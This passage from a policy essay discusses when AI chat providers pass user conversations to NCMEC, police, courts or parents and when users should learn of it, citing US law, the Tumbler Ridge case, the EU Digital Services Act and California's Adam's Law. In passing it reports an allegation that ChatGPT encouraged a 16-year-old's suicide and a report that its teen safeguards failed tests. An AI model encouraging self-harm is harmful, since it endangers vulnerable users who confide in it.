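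These messages concern the suspension. Telling a suspect about the report itself could endanger a child who might testify, so the provider should normally let the police decide when the suspect finds out.

Section 2702 of Title 18 allows email and cloud companies to voluntarily give US authorities the contents of messages without a court order if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it. This emergency exception neither requires nor forbids notifying the user. It isn't settled whether the same law covers AI assistants. Google says it notifies users once it learns that the emergency has passed, which is a reasonable rule for AI providers too.

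A provider that receives a court order for a log must hand it over or challenge the order. It can tell the user unless a court forbids it. British Columbia is now trying to get the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history through a court order. OpenAI gave the logs to the RCMP after the attack but refused to share them with the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

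Police can also get a conversation without involving the provider. The AZB describes a Missouri student who told ChatGPT that he had damaged 17 parked cars. Investigators found the chat on his phone, which he had given them permission to search.

| Who is told | Does the provider have a choice? | When the user should be told |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, about child sexual abuse material | No, once it knows of the material | About a suspension, at once; about the report, when the police agree |
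| Police, in an emergency | Yes | When the danger has passed |
| Police or a litigant with a court order | No, unless it successfully challenges the order | Before disclosure if possible, or when a court's ban on notice ends |
| A parent or chosen contact | Yes, unless a law requires the alert | At the same time, unless that would increase the danger |

After a voluntary report to the police, the provider has a better reason not to tell the user than after an internal flag, because officers may be about to act. The 90-day limit proposed earlier should still apply, and the provider should ask the police before extending it. If the police find nothing, the provider should tell the user what it reported and correct its own records. If the engineer's manager had called the police himself, the engineer would at least know who had accused her.

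### New duties to report

After Tumbler Ridge, CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argued that Parliament had never established what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act might already apply. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. As with the duty to give reasons, whether Article 18 applies depends largely on whether ChatGPT's private chats count as hosting.

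California will make alerts to parents compulsory from July 2027 under Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. It also covers crisis referrals and checks on users' ages. ChatGPT failed tests tied to all three requirements, according to a Youth AI Safety Institute report covered in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, sponsored the law, so it has an interest in showing that the law is needed. OpenAI also endorsed the law but disputes the tests.

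If legislators create a similar duty to report threats to the police, and penalize a company for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent person, its safest course is to report almost everything. The engineer's provider might well report her remark about her manager because that is safer than having to defend a decision not to. A better law would require trained staff to read the session before it is reported, protect a company that made a reasonable decision and recorded its reasons, and require every company to publish how many reports it sent and how many the police found useful.
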